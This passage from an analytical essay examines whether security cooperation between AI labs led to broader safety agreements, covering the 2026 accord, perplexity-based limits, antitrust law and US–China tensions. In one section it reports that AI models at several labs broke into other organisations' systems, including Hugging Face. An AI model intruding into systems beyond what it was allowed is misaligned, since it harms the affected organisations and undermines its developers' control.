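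A comparison of these names with those of the people who worked on the SL5 draft or at the Forum would be incomplete, because 267 of the 1,134 people on an early copy of the list were anonymous (akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*). Even a large overlap would not show that one effort led to the other, since someone who worries about AI might join both independently. The best-known signatories are mostly founders, chief scientists and alignment researchers. One of them, Ethan Perez of Anthropic, also worked on the 2025 tests of OpenAI's models, but this connects two pieces of safety work and does not show that security work led to either.

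The two companies' leaders had also taken similar positions on slowing AI development before the employees' statement. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. The following week, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international organisation that could slow it (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). Altman later said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

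### The cyberdefence letter and the White House accord

OpenAI's open letter of August 2026, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, is about protecting hospitals, water utilities and other organisations that criminals might attack with AI. It calls on frontier AI companies to give these defenders access to models, money and training, and to share threat assessments and good monitoring practices. Organisations can apply to sign the letter, but signing does not commit them to anything specific.

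The letter therefore has little to do with protecting weights. It also appeared after the July statement, so it cannot have helped bring that statement about. Companies could still use contacts made through this work for later talks about safety, but the letter does not propose this.

In the accord of 29 September, six AI companies promised internal controls and audits, and agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

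Four of the accord's six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to the Forum. The other two, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, do not. Forum members Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The overlap is weak evidence that the Forum produced the accord, since any agreement between leading American labs would include most of the four companies in both groups.

### Pachocki's limits and Amodei's law

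In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). On 22 November he proposed a way to set common limits, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, measured on some of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. A later model that scored about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, began solving open mathematics problems that OpenAI had set it. OpenAI's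 Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68 (The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*).

Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a common limit until they reached a milestone in monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to the systems that read a model's step-by-step reasoning. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply. Labs also use different test data, so they would have to agree on how to compare results. Even then, better reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a lab could build a much stronger model without crossing such a limit.

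Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. That could make rivals race harder, as the Foresight Institute had warned, but it could also help build trust, because OpenAI gave up something valuable before anyone else had agreed to do the same. By 23 November no other lab had publicly responded, and nobody had signed an agreement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026).

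This proposal contains the clearest sign of a channel being reused for another purpose. A passage quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, cites the labs' promise to develop standards under the White House accord and suggests that discussing perplexity could help them do so. The labs could then use meetings set up for audits and good practice to negotiate limits. But those meetings began with a broad safety accord, so they are better evidence for starting with easier matters in general than for starting with security.

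Amodei's essay of 30 November, which announced that Anthropic was delaying a training run, relied more on government. It called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and for governments to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic carried out the delay alone, but the proposals would bind companies only if lawmakers adopted them.

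The leaders agree more about the need for outside rules than about who should enforce them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in July Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body under federal oversight. Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Trust between security engineers would do little to settle this disagreement.

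### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Both restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They also moved up their plans to switch their own systems to newer cryptography, to the first half of 2027 (OpenAI).

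This is unusually close cooperation for two companies that rarely issue joint statements. They withheld results that would have brought both scientific prestige, and neither used the discovery to embarrass the other. Their statement mentions work with the government but no earlier arrangement between the labs. This cooperation came after the safety proposals of 2025 and 2026, so it could not have led to them, but it could make later agreements easier.

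Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated by keeping the cryptographic weaknesses secret for a while, but their cooperation seems to have had limits. The National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). They appear to have continued, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Labs could make the same argument against slowing AI development in general.

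### Other reasons to cooperate

A shared danger explains much of the timing. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the employees' statement appeared a week later. By late September, its competitors Anthropic, Meta and Google had reported that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). The June calls for a way to slow down came before these disclosures, but the labs already shared a concern about AI taking over more of their research.

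Government pressure matters most in explaining the accord and the cryptography statement. Before the July statement, officials had blocked two Anthropic models and made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. Companies facing such decisions had good reason to seek more predictable rules. Pressure explains the July statement less well, because its signatories were asking the government to do more.

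Employees also pushed for change. More than 1,200 signatures give executives a reason to act, especially when competitors would gladly hire some of the signatories. But Amodei also signed, and OpenAI helped with the wording, so the push did not come from staff alone.

Commercial interest is harder to assess because a leading lab might hope common limits would preserve its lead, while a lab that is behind might hope they would help it catch up. A company that already spends heavily on safety would also benefit if its rivals had to do the same. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. The rise may have had other causes and does not show what Amodei's motives were, but the announcement did not scare investors away.

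These explanations don't rule out a smaller contribution from security work. Labs that already had each other's contact details may have found it easier to respond to the incidents of 2026. But the danger and political pressure could have led to most of the same statements without that help.

### Why slowing down is legally harder than sharing warnings

American antitrust law makes it particularly difficult for labs to move from cooperating on security to agreeing on restraint. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as automatically illegal, even when the companies meant well.

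If a lab tells a competitor which network addresses hackers used in an attempt to steal its weights, both labs can block the addresses and go on competing as before. If the two labs instead agree not to train any model beyond a certain level until they have better monitoring, their customers might have to wait longer for a better product. A court could therefore see the agreement as a restriction of output.

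The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, or defences against them, for cybersecurity purposes. Congress passed the law for a limited period, so the exemption depends on renewals. It doesn't cover some topics that labs might discuss at the same meeting, such as prices or release dates.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) compares four options that Alaga and Schuett described in 2023 for pausing development after a model fails a safety test.

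| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Labs sign a contract to pause when one lab's model fails | Considerable, because courts may treat it as illegal in itself |
| Each lab promises a shared auditor to pause when any lab's model fails | Some, though labs could argue for the rule of reason |
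| A law requires labs to pause | None |

Anthropic's delay was a decision of the first kind, and Amodei's proposed law would be of the fourth. A contract between labs based on Pachocki's common limits would resemble the second. Felstead notes that OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it could also raise antitrust problems once the companies agreed on details.

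Felstead expects courts to accept most ordinary safety cooperation, such as joint testing. However, a company may avoid even lawful cooperation if it fears an expensive investigation. Anthropic asked regulators for clearer guidance in 2024, well before it called for an industry slowdown. Felstead discusses several ways to reduce the uncertainty:

- Congress could pass an exemption for sharing information about dangerous AI models, based on the 2015 cybersecurity law.
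- It could amend a 1993 law on joint research to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.
- Labs could ask the Justice Department in advance how it would respond to a particular plan.

The first idea would mostly protect the cooperation labs already find easiest. A draft of such a law covers exchanges of "information or assistance", which may not include an agreement to stop training. The second idea deals with pauses directly but needs careful limits, because companies could otherwise invoke safety to protect their profits. Official guidance is quicker than legislation but does not prevent customers from suing.

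### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their main evidence is that Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing down, and that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

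The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to a joint decision, which they say would make subscriptions less valuable. To win, they would need to show that the companies made an agreement. Public support for the same idea may not be enough, since executives can agree with an essay without promising each other anything.

Company lawyers would still be cautious, partly because the damages could be large. Successful plaintiffs in antitrust cases can usually recover three times their losses. Suppose 50 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made a year's service worth 5 percent less. The subscribers' loss would be $600 million, and the companies could owe $1.8 billion.

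Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin (Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Both could be right about different kinds of work. Labs can test each other's models without promising to limit their own work, while common limits on training need more legal protection.

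Antitrust law may also explain why the July statement took the form of a request to Washington. American courts generally allow competitors to lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition. But antitrust law also weakens the sequencing argument, because two labs that came to trust each other completely through security work could still be legally unable to sign the agreement they wanted.

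### How far the evidence supports the argument for labs

There is good evidence that rival labs can cooperate on security while competing fiercely, but weaker evidence that this has led to wider safety cooperation. The labs have exchanged test results and agreed to hold meetings on standards, but no public agreement commits one lab to slow down if another does.

The best evidence of a connection between security and safety cooperation is the Forum's agreement, which covers both attacks on models and signs of dangerous abilities. Labs can therefore use the same contacts and rules for security problems and some harder safety problems. However, the labs' lawyers included both subjects from the start, so the agreement does not show that security cooperation led to wider safety cooperation. It is also unclear how often labs share warnings about dangerous abilities.

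The evaluator METR's work may be another case of security cooperation leading to wider safety cooperation. After testing Anthropic's monitoring system in early 2026, METR reviewed the company's internal data to estimate how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up. It also investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Giving METR access for security work may have made Anthropic more comfortable with a wider review. But METR already specialised in AI safety, and a lab can work with an outside evaluator without having to trust a competitor.

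For American labs, the argument that security cooperation leads to wider safety cooperation is therefore plausible but weakly supported. Security cooperation may have reduced some practical obstacles, but the labs' fear of their own models probably did more to bring them together. The evidence would be stronger if, for example, Forum members used their existing agreement to compare models against a common limit and then held back a model that crossed it.

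### The United States and China

The argument has even less support for the United States and China. When American labs cooperate against Chinese spying and distillation of their models, Chinese companies and officials have a reason to see them as part of an opposing alliance. Closer security cooperation among American labs could therefore make a safety agreement with China harder to reach.

Anthropic's public positions show the tension between security measures and international cooperation. In late July 2026 it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, days before Amodei and many of its employees signed the request for an international effort on pacing (Willison (2026)). A month earlier, Amodei had described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use export controls and supply chains against autocracies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new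 essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, a concept from international relations. A country may take a step it considers defensive, such as closing its laboratories to foreigners or restricting chip exports. Its rival may see this as preparation for an attack and respond in kind, which seems to confirm the first country's fears. Better protection for weights need not have this effect, but it could when governments combine it with open efforts to hold the other side back.

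Chinese state media responded to Amodei's September proposal in much this way. China Daily called it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" and said that a safety framework without China could not be global (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). In his essay, Amodei had openly said that he wanted to slow Chinese progress and widen the American lead. Beijing's objection is reasonable, even though it has its own interest in criticising American companies, because a country is unlikely to accept limits that others designed to keep it behind.

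Some lab employees still want to include China from the beginning. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote when signing the July statement that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. American labs cannot arrange such an agreement by themselves.

The United States and China have agreed on a narrow safety matter without first working together on AI security. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up much, and the agreement included no inspections. It is weak evidence that a broader agreement is possible, but it suggests that rival states can start with a safety risk they both fear.

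No public evidence shows that joint security work has led to a wider AI safety agreement between the two countries, though private talks may have gone further.
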